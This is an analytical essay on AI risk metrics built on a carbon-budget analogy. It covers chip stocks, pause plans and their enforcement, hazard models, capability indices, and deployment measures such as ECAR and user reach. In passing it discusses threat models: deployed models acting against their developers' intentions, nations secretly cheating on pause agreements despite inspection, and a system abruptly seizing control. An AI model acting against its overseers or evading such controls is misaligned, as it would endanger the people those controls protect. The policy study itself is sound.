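Chips differ in speed, so a count needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

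Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The total bought had tripled within the year, so companies added roughly 13 million in 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held through 2026, companies bought another 33 million this year, for a total of around 50 million.

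A second method gives a somewhat higher total. Liang (2026) reported in August, in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, that more than 60 very large data centres hold about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed computing power. That implies a total of 44 million in July, compared with about 33 million extrapolated from sales. The 44 million is probably too high, because the 12 million includes sites still under construction. It is about a third higher than the sales-based total, while most of Epoch AI's own error ranges span a factor of about two.

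The amount of work one H100-equivalent represents also changes over time. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a November 2026 finding that the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and the links between chips, which the H100-equivalent leaves out. A regulator who capped H100-equivalents would have missed a 1.8-fold gain in agent capacity per unit that year.

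Chips also wear out, typically after three to six years, according to Epoch AI. Developers stop training frontier models on them before they fail. In Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. Because chips wear out, they are more like methane than CO2. If sales levelled off and every chip lasted five years, the stock would settle at five years' worth of sales. Wear has little effect on the stock at present because sales are growing so fast that about 60 percent of all the chips ever sold are less than a year old.

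### Who holds them

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the chips then running. OpenAI used the most, at about 1.7 million.

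Much of the rest served cloud customers or ran the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Those chips still belong in a count of potential training capacity, since a contract can move them to frontier research within weeks. This year Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

Governments making an agreement would also need to know where the chips are, and counts by location are less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. An inventory based on legal sales and domestic production would have missed all the smuggled chips.

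Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, and three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them. A registry could number each chip as it leaves the factory and require owners to report every transfer, with penalties for missing chips. Huawei's chips come from a separate Chinese supply chain, so the registry would need China's cooperation.

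### What a pause does while chips accumulate

Most pause proposals stem from fear of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. If the gains come from better algorithms running on existing chips, the process doesn't have to wait for new factories and could be short. Its length depends partly on how many chips are available when it starts.

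*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab during the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The lab's total compute quadruples every year, and it normally uses half for research into more capable models. If it waits a year before starting, it has four times as much compute, so one eighth of the new total equals half of the old one. With that eighth it can repeat the full-speed path exactly, reaching every milestone a year late. This frees three eighths of its compute for safety research.

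Gan uses this replay result to show how a lab could learn first and develop afterwards. The pause achieves less if the lab then goes back to spending half its compute on research. After a 12-month pause, it would have four times the research compute it would otherwise have had at the same stage, which in the model doubles the speed of research. Solving the equations for this case gives a period of about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the end by only five months. After a two-year pause, the period lasts about six and a half months. A pause keeps its full value only if something limits the research share afterwards, and that limit has to fall fourfold for each year of waiting.

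Plan A, a proposal from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, would let chips accumulate for much longer than that. Gan (2026) gives its timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They stop advancing the frontier in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and training runs take place only in audited data centres.

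*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a criticism that the research organisation Forethought published in July 2026, focuses on what happens to chips in the meantime. Under Plan A, developers stop improving their software from about 2030 and gain capability by adding hardware. The AI Futures Project expects the compute stock to grow about fivefold a year until 2034 and then between 1.3- and 2-fold a year. After three years of fivefold growth, the stock would be about 100 times larger by the start of 2033. One more year at that rate and six years of slower growth would multiply it by roughly another 100 by 2040.

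The AI Futures Project also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after a hundredfold increase, the explosion would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than at 2030's compute. By 2040 compute would have grown tenfold four times, making the explosion 5^4 = 625 times faster, which Forethought rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year at 2030's compute would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

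Those figures depend heavily on the fivefold estimate. Under the square-root relationship in Gan's model, a tenfold increase in compute speeds up research only 3.2-fold, so the same explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and just under four days in 2040. Both relationships are judgements, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, but even the milder one leaves a government very little time to respond.

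Algorithms accumulate as well. Plan A lets companies research new methods but makes them publish the results, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A government or company that broke the deal could use all the banned methods almost immediately. More projects would become able to do this through the 2030s as they acquired enough chips.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A, as Forethought acknowledges. If an intelligence explosion were coming anyway and were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up would do little additional harm. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and an explosion carried a 10 percent risk of extinction, a failed Plan A would have created that risk by supplying the missing chips.

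### Whether the deal would hold

Plan A tries to prevent a collapse by having the United States and China each threaten to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and nearly all Chinese ones would be in Canada. Chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep working.

The threat to destroy a cheater's data centres may not be credible. Plan A needs a country to strike first when it detects cheating, knowing that its own data centres will be destroyed in return, whereas nuclear deterrence works by making each side afraid to strike first. Forethought expects the cheater to have copied its models and algorithms elsewhere by then. The agreement also lets each country keep some chips in storage, out of reach, in proportion to what it held before the deal. America would have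 ten times as much compute as China in storage, but less than twice as much in use by 2040. China would therefore be worse placed for any race that followed if it carried out the threat.

Growing chip stocks also shorten the time a country has to react if another cheats on a pause. In Gan's model of two countries that pause together, the follower starts six months behind. If it cheated from the beginning, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability level. If it started cheating after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The capability gap would be the same in each case, but the follower would have more chips later in the pause, so its secret research would go faster.

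A shorter window means inspectors must find cheating sooner, which costs more. Each country will pay for inspection only up to what it gains from the agreement. In the example, the cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The exact dates mean little because they depend on illustrative values for how much each country cares about winning and surviving, but the shrinking of the window depends only on compute growth.

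Gan's example has compute quadrupling every year, which is faster than Plan A expects during its pause. At about 1.6-fold a year, the middle of Plan A's later range, compute would grow tenfold in five years. At Gan's rate, that takes about 20 months. On these numbers, the pause would come close to its breaking point just as it was due to end. Plan A would also narrow the gap between the two countries' chip stocks. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months at the start, which is already too short.

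### Freezing chips or freezing software

An alternative to Plan A is to stop building chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. This keeps the overhang small, so there is less damage if the agreement breaks down.

The case for Plan A's choice rests on how each kind of progress affects safety. With plenty of chips, developers can get more capability from very large models that reason in readable text, which people can check. With few chips, they would have to look for efficiency, which may lead to models that reason in internal numbers nobody can read, sometimes called neuralese. Spare chips can also run safety research, as in the replay result. Algorithms can leak too, since a stolen one fits on a memory stick, while a secret data centre needs a building and a great deal of electricity.

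Forethought accepts that adding hardware is probably the safer way to gain capability, but leans towards starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. A freeze on chips could be lifted later, but reversing a hardware buildup would mean destroying data centres and factories worth trillions of dollars, which few governments would agree to. It suggests addressing the leaks by improving security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale.

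The argument from reversibility is weaker than it looks, because software progress is also hard to undo. Even a government that can dismantle a data centre can't make thousands of researchers forget a method. If software went too far during a chip freeze, building more chips would let people run that software on a larger scale. Freezing chips still has one clear advantage, which is that inspectors can see them.

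### A cap on chips as a budget

The link between compute and speed allows a calculation that resembles a carbon budget. Suppose that an intelligence explosion would take a year with today's chips and that governments want it to take at least six months. If ten times the compute means five times the speed, the stock of compute could grow 2.7-fold before the speed doubles. If speed grows with the square root of compute, the stock could grow fourfold. At the 2025 growth rate, the world would reach those limits in about 11 and 15 months, respectively.

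But staying under the cap would not stop development. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second at peak. Fifty million of them running at 30 percent of peak would perform about 10^30 FLOP every year, enough for 100,000 training runs at the EU threshold. Unlike a carbon budget, which runs out, a chip cap limits how fast developers can progress but not how far.

Since chips wear out, a regulator could enforce the cap by limiting yearly production, much as climate scientists would limit methane. If chips last five years, a cap of 50 million H100-equivalents would allow 10 million new ones a year, fewer than buyers added in 2025. This is more practical than measuring every training run because there are only a few large manufacturers to watch.

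Algorithmic progress would loosen the cap, as it does a training-compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, governments would have to cut the chip stock by two-thirds a year to compensate. Most chips now in use are less than a year old and will work for several more years, so even if production stopped completely, governments would have to switch off working chips to shrink the stock that quickly.

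## Using the capability of the most advanced system as the measure

A limit on frontier capability would set how capable AI may become, which a cap on chips cannot do. A cheaper training method would let developers reach that limit sooner but would not raise it.

Frontier capability, however, is a maximum, while cumulative emissions are a sum. Ten power stations that each emit a tonne of CO2 add ten tonnes to the total, but ten companies that each match the best existing system leave the frontier unchanged. Many easy tasks don't add up to a hard one either. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page tracking what AI systems can do, the nonprofit METR counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split up the work and finish in an hour. Debugging a complex system is harder to split up, because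 each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

The capability of the most advanced system can accumulate, because each new record adds to the last. Lowering it would mean deleting the best systems and forgetting how to build them, so it passes the persistence test for a budget. It fails the test of interchangeable units, because an advance counts only when it raises the maximum. A company that goes from far behind the leader to just behind it uses none of the budget, however large its improvement.

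### Putting a number on the frontier

Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score, and it infers which benchmarks are harder from the results of models tested on more than one. Epoch AI set the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

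The highest value in Epoch AI's September 2026 table is 162.48, for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. The table lists 16 other models released between then and 2 August, none with a higher value. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models that reason step by step, the highest value has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate it would reach about 169 in December 2026. The 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.33 to 165.76, a range equal to about five and a half months of progress.

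A model's index score can also change when the model does not, because Epoch AI estimates all its scores together and new results can change old scores. In June, the news site ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for Claude Fable 5. By September, the score had risen by about a point and a half. If governments had capped the frontier at 162 in June, the model would have exceeded the legal limit by September.

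METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of more than a hundred software tasks, then finds the human completion time at which an AI system succeeds on half the tasks. This is the system's 50 percent time horizon. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's 2026 update, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

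That growth has exceeded what the test can reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A regulator would therefore have the least accurate readings near the limit, where accuracy matters most. METR also publishes results only for models that are already public, so a company could pass the limit with an internal system long before METR published a result.

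Both measures combine abilities that improve at different rates. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and its own tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index despite being very good in its field. A system that excelled at designing pathogens but did little else might not raise the measured frontier.

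Neither measure has a unit that corresponds to a fixed amount of danger. Epoch AI designed its scale so that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but says that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. When it launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so going from 150 to 160 or from 160 to 170 would roughly quadruple it, but nobody knows which rise would add more danger. Squaring every index value would also leave the models ranked in the same order.

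A regulator could instead define the unit by danger, so that one point is any advance that adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, H. The conversion rate would then be constant by definition. But someone would still have to work out how many points separate two real models, which is as hard as estimating the conversion rate in the first place.

### State hazard and step hazard

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates state risks, which build up with time, from step risks, which come with a particular event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk, because the total danger grows for as long as people remain exposed. Building the first AI that far surpasses people is a step risk, because the danger comes with the system and does not build up in the years before it.

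The distinction between state and step hazard also applies to each advance of the frontier. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) explains that state hazard accrues every month because a model in use has repeated opportunities to be misused or to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, which is itself dangerous.

Call frontier capability F. Let h(F) be the state hazard per month at that level, and k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The hazard rate in a given month is then

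hazard rate = h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt

where dF/dt is the speed of the frontier. Adding this up over time gives the cumulative hazard:

H = ∫ h(F) dt + ∫ k(F) dF

The step term no longer contains time because speed multiplied by time is the capability gained. Suppose the frontier advances 10 points and each point carries a step hazard of 0.01. If the frontier advances one point a month, the hazard rate is 0.01 a month for ten months, so H is 0.1. If it advances two points a month, the hazard rate doubles to 0.02 a month but lasts only five months, so H is still 0.1.

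If all hazard were step hazard of this kind, H would depend only on where the frontier started and ended. The same path independence makes a carbon budget possible, with k in the role of warming per tonne of CO2. k could differ between capability levels, as long as it didn't depend on when or how fast the frontier reached them. Stopping would also work as it does for CO2, because a frontier that stood still would add no further hazard.

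To keep the probability of catastrophe below 10 percent, H must stay below 0.105, which would set a budget for how far the frontier can rise. Nobody has measured k even to within a factor of ten, so the values here are only illustrative. If k is 0.01 per point, the frontier could rise by 10.5 points, which is nine months of progress at the recent rate. If k is 0.001, it could rise by 105 points, which would take seven and a half years.

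### What makes the path matter

Path independence fails if a stronger model stays dangerous after its developer has built it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models 18 months of full-speed development with a baseline 75 percent probability of catastrophe, split evenly between state hazard and step hazard. The 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and the even split is Gan's assumption.

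A 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of H = ln 4, or about 1.386, because 1 − e^(−ln 4) = 1 − 1/4. State hazard and step hazard each make up half of this, or 0.693. Suppose developers advance at half the speed and learn nothing about safety in the extra time. They spend twice as many months at every level, so state hazard doubles to 1.386, while step hazard stays at 0.693. The total rises to 2.079, or ln 8, so the probability of catastrophe rises to 1 − 1/8, or 87.5 percent. If all the hazard had been step hazard, the probability would have stayed at 75 percent.

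The same calculation works for other mixtures and speeds. In each row of this table, the frontier ends at the same level:

| Where the hazard comes from | Half speed | Original speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All step, proportional to speed | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half state, half step | 87.5% | 75% | 65% |
| All state | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| All step, rising with the square of speed | 50% | 75% | 94% |
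| Half state, half step rising with the square of speed | 82% | 75% | 82% |

The direction of these effects doesn't depend on the 75 percent starting point, which is high. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10 percent. If the probability starts at 10 percent and half the hazard is state hazard, halving the speed raises the probability to about 15 percent.

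State hazard resembles a positive zero emissions commitment in climate science, where warming would continue after emissions stopped. Even if governments froze the frontier, H would keep growing by h(F) every month. A limit on capability would therefore have no fixed relation to total risk. The permitted level would have to depend on how long the limit was meant to last, and under a permanent limit H would grow indefinitely.

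Step hazard can also depend on speed. Two systems that arrive in the same month might be more dangerous than two that arrive a year apart, because testers have less time to study one before they must judge the next. If the hazard rate rises with the square of speed, the hazard per unit of capability rises in proportion to speed. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, each point would then add 2.3 times as much hazard as at 6 points a year, the rate Epoch AI found for models that don't reason step by step.

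When state hazard and this kind of step hazard occur together, both very slow and very fast development are dangerous. If v is the speed of development, each unit of capability adds h/v in state hazard and kv in step hazard, and the total is smallest when v = √(h/k). In the last row of the table, the original speed happens to be the safest. If state hazard made up only a quarter of the original total, the safest speed would be about 58 percent of the original.

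Slowing down can also give researchers time to make later systems safer. Gan represents this as a stock of safety knowledge, S, that multiplies every later hazard by e^(−S). In the calibrated example, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A 12-month pause at the start leaves 36 percent of the original hazard, so H falls from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018 of state hazard, which is small because the early models are not very dangerous. The total of 0.511 gives a 40 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent without the pause.

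The frontier reaches the same level either way but the risk differs greatly, so path independence fails badly here. But Gan chose the 8.3 percent to reproduce another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that strict safety assessments would lower the risk to about 40 percent. In 2022 McAleese guessed a much slower decline, from a starting risk of 50 percent by about one percentage point for each year of work on making AI safe. That removes roughly 3 percent of the hazard in a year, compared with 64 percent at Gan's rate. In Gan's example, the first month of waiting removes about 0.115 from H and adds about 0.002. At McAleese's rate it would remove about 0.003, only slightly more than it adds.

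A pause can lower the risk in this model even if safety researchers learn nothing, because the lab resumes with more compute and spends fewer months at the later, more dangerous levels. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of state hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 later, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points. A pause that begins after about the thirteenth month raises the probability, because by then the AI system on hold is dangerous.

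This is the opposite of the usual worry about a compute overhang. It holds because Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If it rises more than proportionally, the rush after a pause could add more danger than it avoids. The formula also leaves out governments' need for time to respond, which was the main objection to letting chips accumulate.

### The case for faster development

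Some economists argue that people who want to avoid a catastrophe should usually want technology to advance faster. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider technology as a whole, including AI. In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so all hazard is state hazard, and faster progress shortens the time spent at every level.

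The argument covers two cases. If the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero quickly enough, cumulative hazard is finite, and faster progress reduces it by bringing the safe period nearer. If it doesn't, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed, so moving faster doesn't raise the long-run probability. Stopping permanently also guarantees a catastrophe, because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, for example, the probability reaches 63 percent after a thousand years.

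Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the future to be safer because people will be richer. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate first rises with technology and then falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. In their simulation, today's hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year and the probability of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that probability by only about 0.7 percentage points.

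They also consider step hazard, with a hazard rate proportional to speed to the power ζ (zeta). Without a policy response, faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, raises it if ζ is above 1 and doesn't change it if ζ is 1. The economist Charles Jones assumes that ζ is 1 in models that compare new technology to Russian roulette. In such a model, stopping early reduces the total risk because it avoids the later steps, but slowing down does not.

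A good policy response moves the dividing line above 1, because faster progress makes each month more dangerous and the government then spends more on safety that month. But this result assumes that one safety measure can protect against many risky projects at once, as testing wastewater for new viruses does. Safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself doesn't do this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the effect, and they expect that other plausible models would not give the same result.

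The latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes its passage on hazard that rises more than proportionally with speed. In that case, faster growth adds step hazard, so the safest rate can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard. The last row of the table is an example.

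What this implies for AI depends on several assumptions. One is that the acceleration applies to everything that affects the hazard rate, including defences. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative hazard is 2 and the probability of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, cumulative hazard is infinite and the probability of survival is zero.

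A faster AI frontier could easily resemble Gan's counterexample, where safety knowledge grows mainly with months of research, so faster progress leaves less protection in place when each danger arrives. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, protection depends on the level of technology, so it arrives together with the danger. Some protection against AI does come with capability, since better models can help find software flaws or check other models. But laws, inspection bodies and safety tests take time to develop whatever the models can do. I think the counterexample therefore describes AI more closely than the basic model does, though how much more closely is an empirical question that neither side has answered.

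Most published objections concern the other assumptions. *Book Review*, an online critique, argues that the case holds mainly for static risks and less for transition risks, where many people would place advanced AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely concede this by calling the effect of speed on step hazard ambiguous.

A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, objected to the draft's time scale. People who worry about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100 years, but the draft's graphs covered hundreds of years, and over the first 100 the risk of extinction appeared higher with faster growth. Faster progress can bring a dangerous period nearer and still lower the total risk over all time, so someone who cares mostly about the next few decades could reasonably prefer to go slower.

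*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which nobody makes advanced AI safer. The hazard rate rises with consumption, so faster growth raises it. Because no safe period ever arrives in this model, faster growth only brings the catastrophe sooner.

McAleese points out that a safe superhuman AI could reduce other risks, such as asteroid strikes and engineered pandemics, so there is some reason for haste. Natural risks are too small to matter here. McAleese cites an estimate that they total about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percent a year, while safety work gains one percentage point a year. Delay would stop being worthwhile only if other dangers, mostly man-made, added more than about 1 percent of risk a year.

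### Whether a second developer adds hazard

The formula for H includes only the frontier, but many companies reach each level. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025. Within a year, nine other developers had released models that scored at least as high: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Thinking Machines and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. A record of the frontier includes only the first of these ten crossings.

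The later arrivals probably add state hazard, since more systems in use means more opportunities for harm. Whether they add step hazard depends on what makes a new system dangerous. If the danger lies in the capability level itself, perhaps at a threshold that nobody can locate in advance, the first developer to pass safely has shown that others probably can too. If it lies in each developer's own training, every new system adds a separate risk. Suppose each of ten developers has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at a given level. The combined risk is about 40 percent if their outcomes are independent, but only 5 percent if they all succeed or fail together. Real developers use similar methods and hire from each other, so the combined risk should be somewhere in between.

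Gan calculates the hazard under two assumptions. In the baseline, the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so each of three labs contributes a third of it. In the alternative, each lab contributes a fixed amount. With three labs and a total of ln 4, that amount is 0.462. The probability of catastrophe would then be 37 percent with one lab and 94 percent with six labs at the same speed. Under this assumption, the measure would again be a sum, and a regulator would have to add up every developer's advances, including those well behind the frontier. But a company repeating another's work would use as much of the budget as the company that did it first.

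Extra developers can also raise the risk by making each other hurry. In Gan's model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three labs, but each considers only its own loss. The three labs put half their compute into research and reach the final level in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. With two labs, it would take about 28 months and the probability would be 53 percent. With four, it would take under 15 months and the probability would be 81 percent. The whole increase comes from speed, because this baseline assumes that an extra lab adds no hazard of its own.

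Under a binding common rule that served their joint interest, the three labs would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent. Gan set the strength of the competition to produce the 18-month figure, which makes it an input. The gap between 18 and 69 months also depends on safety research being productive. If the labs learned nothing from the extra time, slowing down would only add state hazard, and they would go at full speed even under the common rule.

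In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model, audits alone don't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. Even if every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, up from 5 percent, the labs would race faster and the risk would fall only to about 54 percent.

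If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from one shared frontier. None would gain a commercial advantage by hurrying, so in the model they slow to the pace of the common rule. There would also be only one advance to count at each level, as the formula for H assumes. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that publication helps foreign rivals. The model also includes only the risk of losing control of AI, not misuse, which publishing the most capable methods could make much easier.

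## Counting the AI systems in use

Frontier capability depends only on the most advanced system, but companies can run a million copies of it. Much of the harm people expect from AI would come from systems in use, for instance when agents act on their own or chatbots advise millions of people. Deployed capability is an attempt to measure this use. It covers how many systems are running, how capable and autonomous they are, how many people and services they reach, and for how long.

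The simplest unit is a copy-month, one copy of a model running for one month. A thousand copies running for ten months make 10,000 copy-months, and so do 10,000 copies running for one. Copy-months add up across companies, and the cumulative total never falls. In this respect they resemble cumulative CO2 emissions more than training compute or chips do. If every copy-month added the same small amount to the cumulative hazard, H, a limit on H would imply a limit on total copy-months.

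Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents is growing 4.6-fold a year. If use grew as fast, a budget ten times as large as all past use would last about 18 months.

Counting copy-months also gives a copy that suggests recipes the same weight as one that can switch off part of a power grid. A useful measure has to weight each copy by what it can do and whom it can affect.

### Weighting compute by autonomy and reach

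Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, takes a weighting scheme from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tightened rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta proposes something similar for the AI systems that developers run inside their own companies, which are often more capable than anything on sale and which few laws cover. The measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR:

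ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is an autonomy factor from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry. R is a reach factor from 0 to 1 that represents the share of users and other computer systems the model could affect if it went wrong, relative to the most widely deployed model.

Mehta's example is an imaginary research agent, Model X, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has broad access to tools and a lasting memory but cannot deploy code on its own authority, so A is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it also writes to a software pipeline that feeds other systems, so R is 0.15. Its ECAR is therefore 3.15 × 10^25. Because the developer has disclosed only part of the model's access to tools, the regulator uses the top of each factor's uncertainty range, 0.85 and 0.25, which gives 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier in the example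 starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it only because of the incomplete disclosure. Model X also falls short on testing and on the reliability of its safe behavior. The developer may not give it more users or tools until independent evaluators have examined it.

ECAR clearly improves on training compute alone because it rises when someone connects a model to other systems. A model in a sealed test environment scores close to zero, though Mehta would set a minimum for very capable models. But ECAR estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do, not how likely the model is to be misaligned. Two models with the same score could have very different chances of causing a catastrophe, so adding up ECARs doesn't give H.

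The scale also moves with the industry. If a rival launches a system twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's autonomy factor falls to 0.35 and its ECAR halves, even though Model X hasn't changed. If the most widely deployed model also doubles its reach, Model X's ECAR falls to a quarter of its original value. Mehta wants the scale to move this way, which makes sense for deciding which systems need the most scrutiny now. But a world total on this scale could fall in a year when AI became more autonomous and more widespread. A budget would need a fixed base year and factors that can rise above 1.

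ECAR could still score a small distilled model too low. With 9 × 10^23 FLOP of counted compute, as in the earlier example, such a model would have an ECAR about 35 times lower than Model X's even at maximum autonomy and reach. "Effective" compute could correct for this only with an efficiency factor that nobody knows well. ECAR also leaves out time, so a model that runs for a month scores the same as one that runs for ten years.

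### Counting users

Regulators could count the people who use a model instead of measuring compute. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do this for the European Commission's research service in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article that a chatbot wrote, because counting such readers would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model.

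Each company that offers a model would report how many people sent the model more than a set number of requests in a month, and the regulator would add up the numbers. Röttger and colleagues reject public figures such as download counts because these measure popularity rather than use. They expect that a reporting threshold in the thousands of users would cover hundreds of companies. Once a model had millions of users, its reach might become a factor in judging its risk.

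Their measure suits the harm they have in mind. A chatbot's slight political slant hardly matters in one conversation, but small influences on millions of people add up, even if the model is far from the frontier. They think this harm is almost certainly happening already. They also say that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, so counting users is most convincing as a measure of harms that most proposals to limit AI risk don't address.

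Measuring reach would also miss some dangerous uses. Model X would have a reach of 400 people, and its connection to the software pipeline would not count. A company running 100,000 agents with hardly any human users would have almost no reach. Röttger and colleagues leave out whether a model is used in a hospital or a power station, and they assume that regulators cannot see what people ask it.

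It's unclear whether reach alone could bring a model under the EU's stricter rules. According to the AI Act's preamble, a model can qualify through either high-impact capabilities or a large market impact due to its reach. An annex presumes such an impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But the Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, concludes that those capabilities are essential. Röttger and colleagues propose reach as one criterion among several.

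### The view that harm accumulates

Other researchers think ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. On the decisive route, an extremely capable system causes the disaster abruptly, for example by seizing control. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived brings it down. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative route with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate.

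The paper illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust in public information. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

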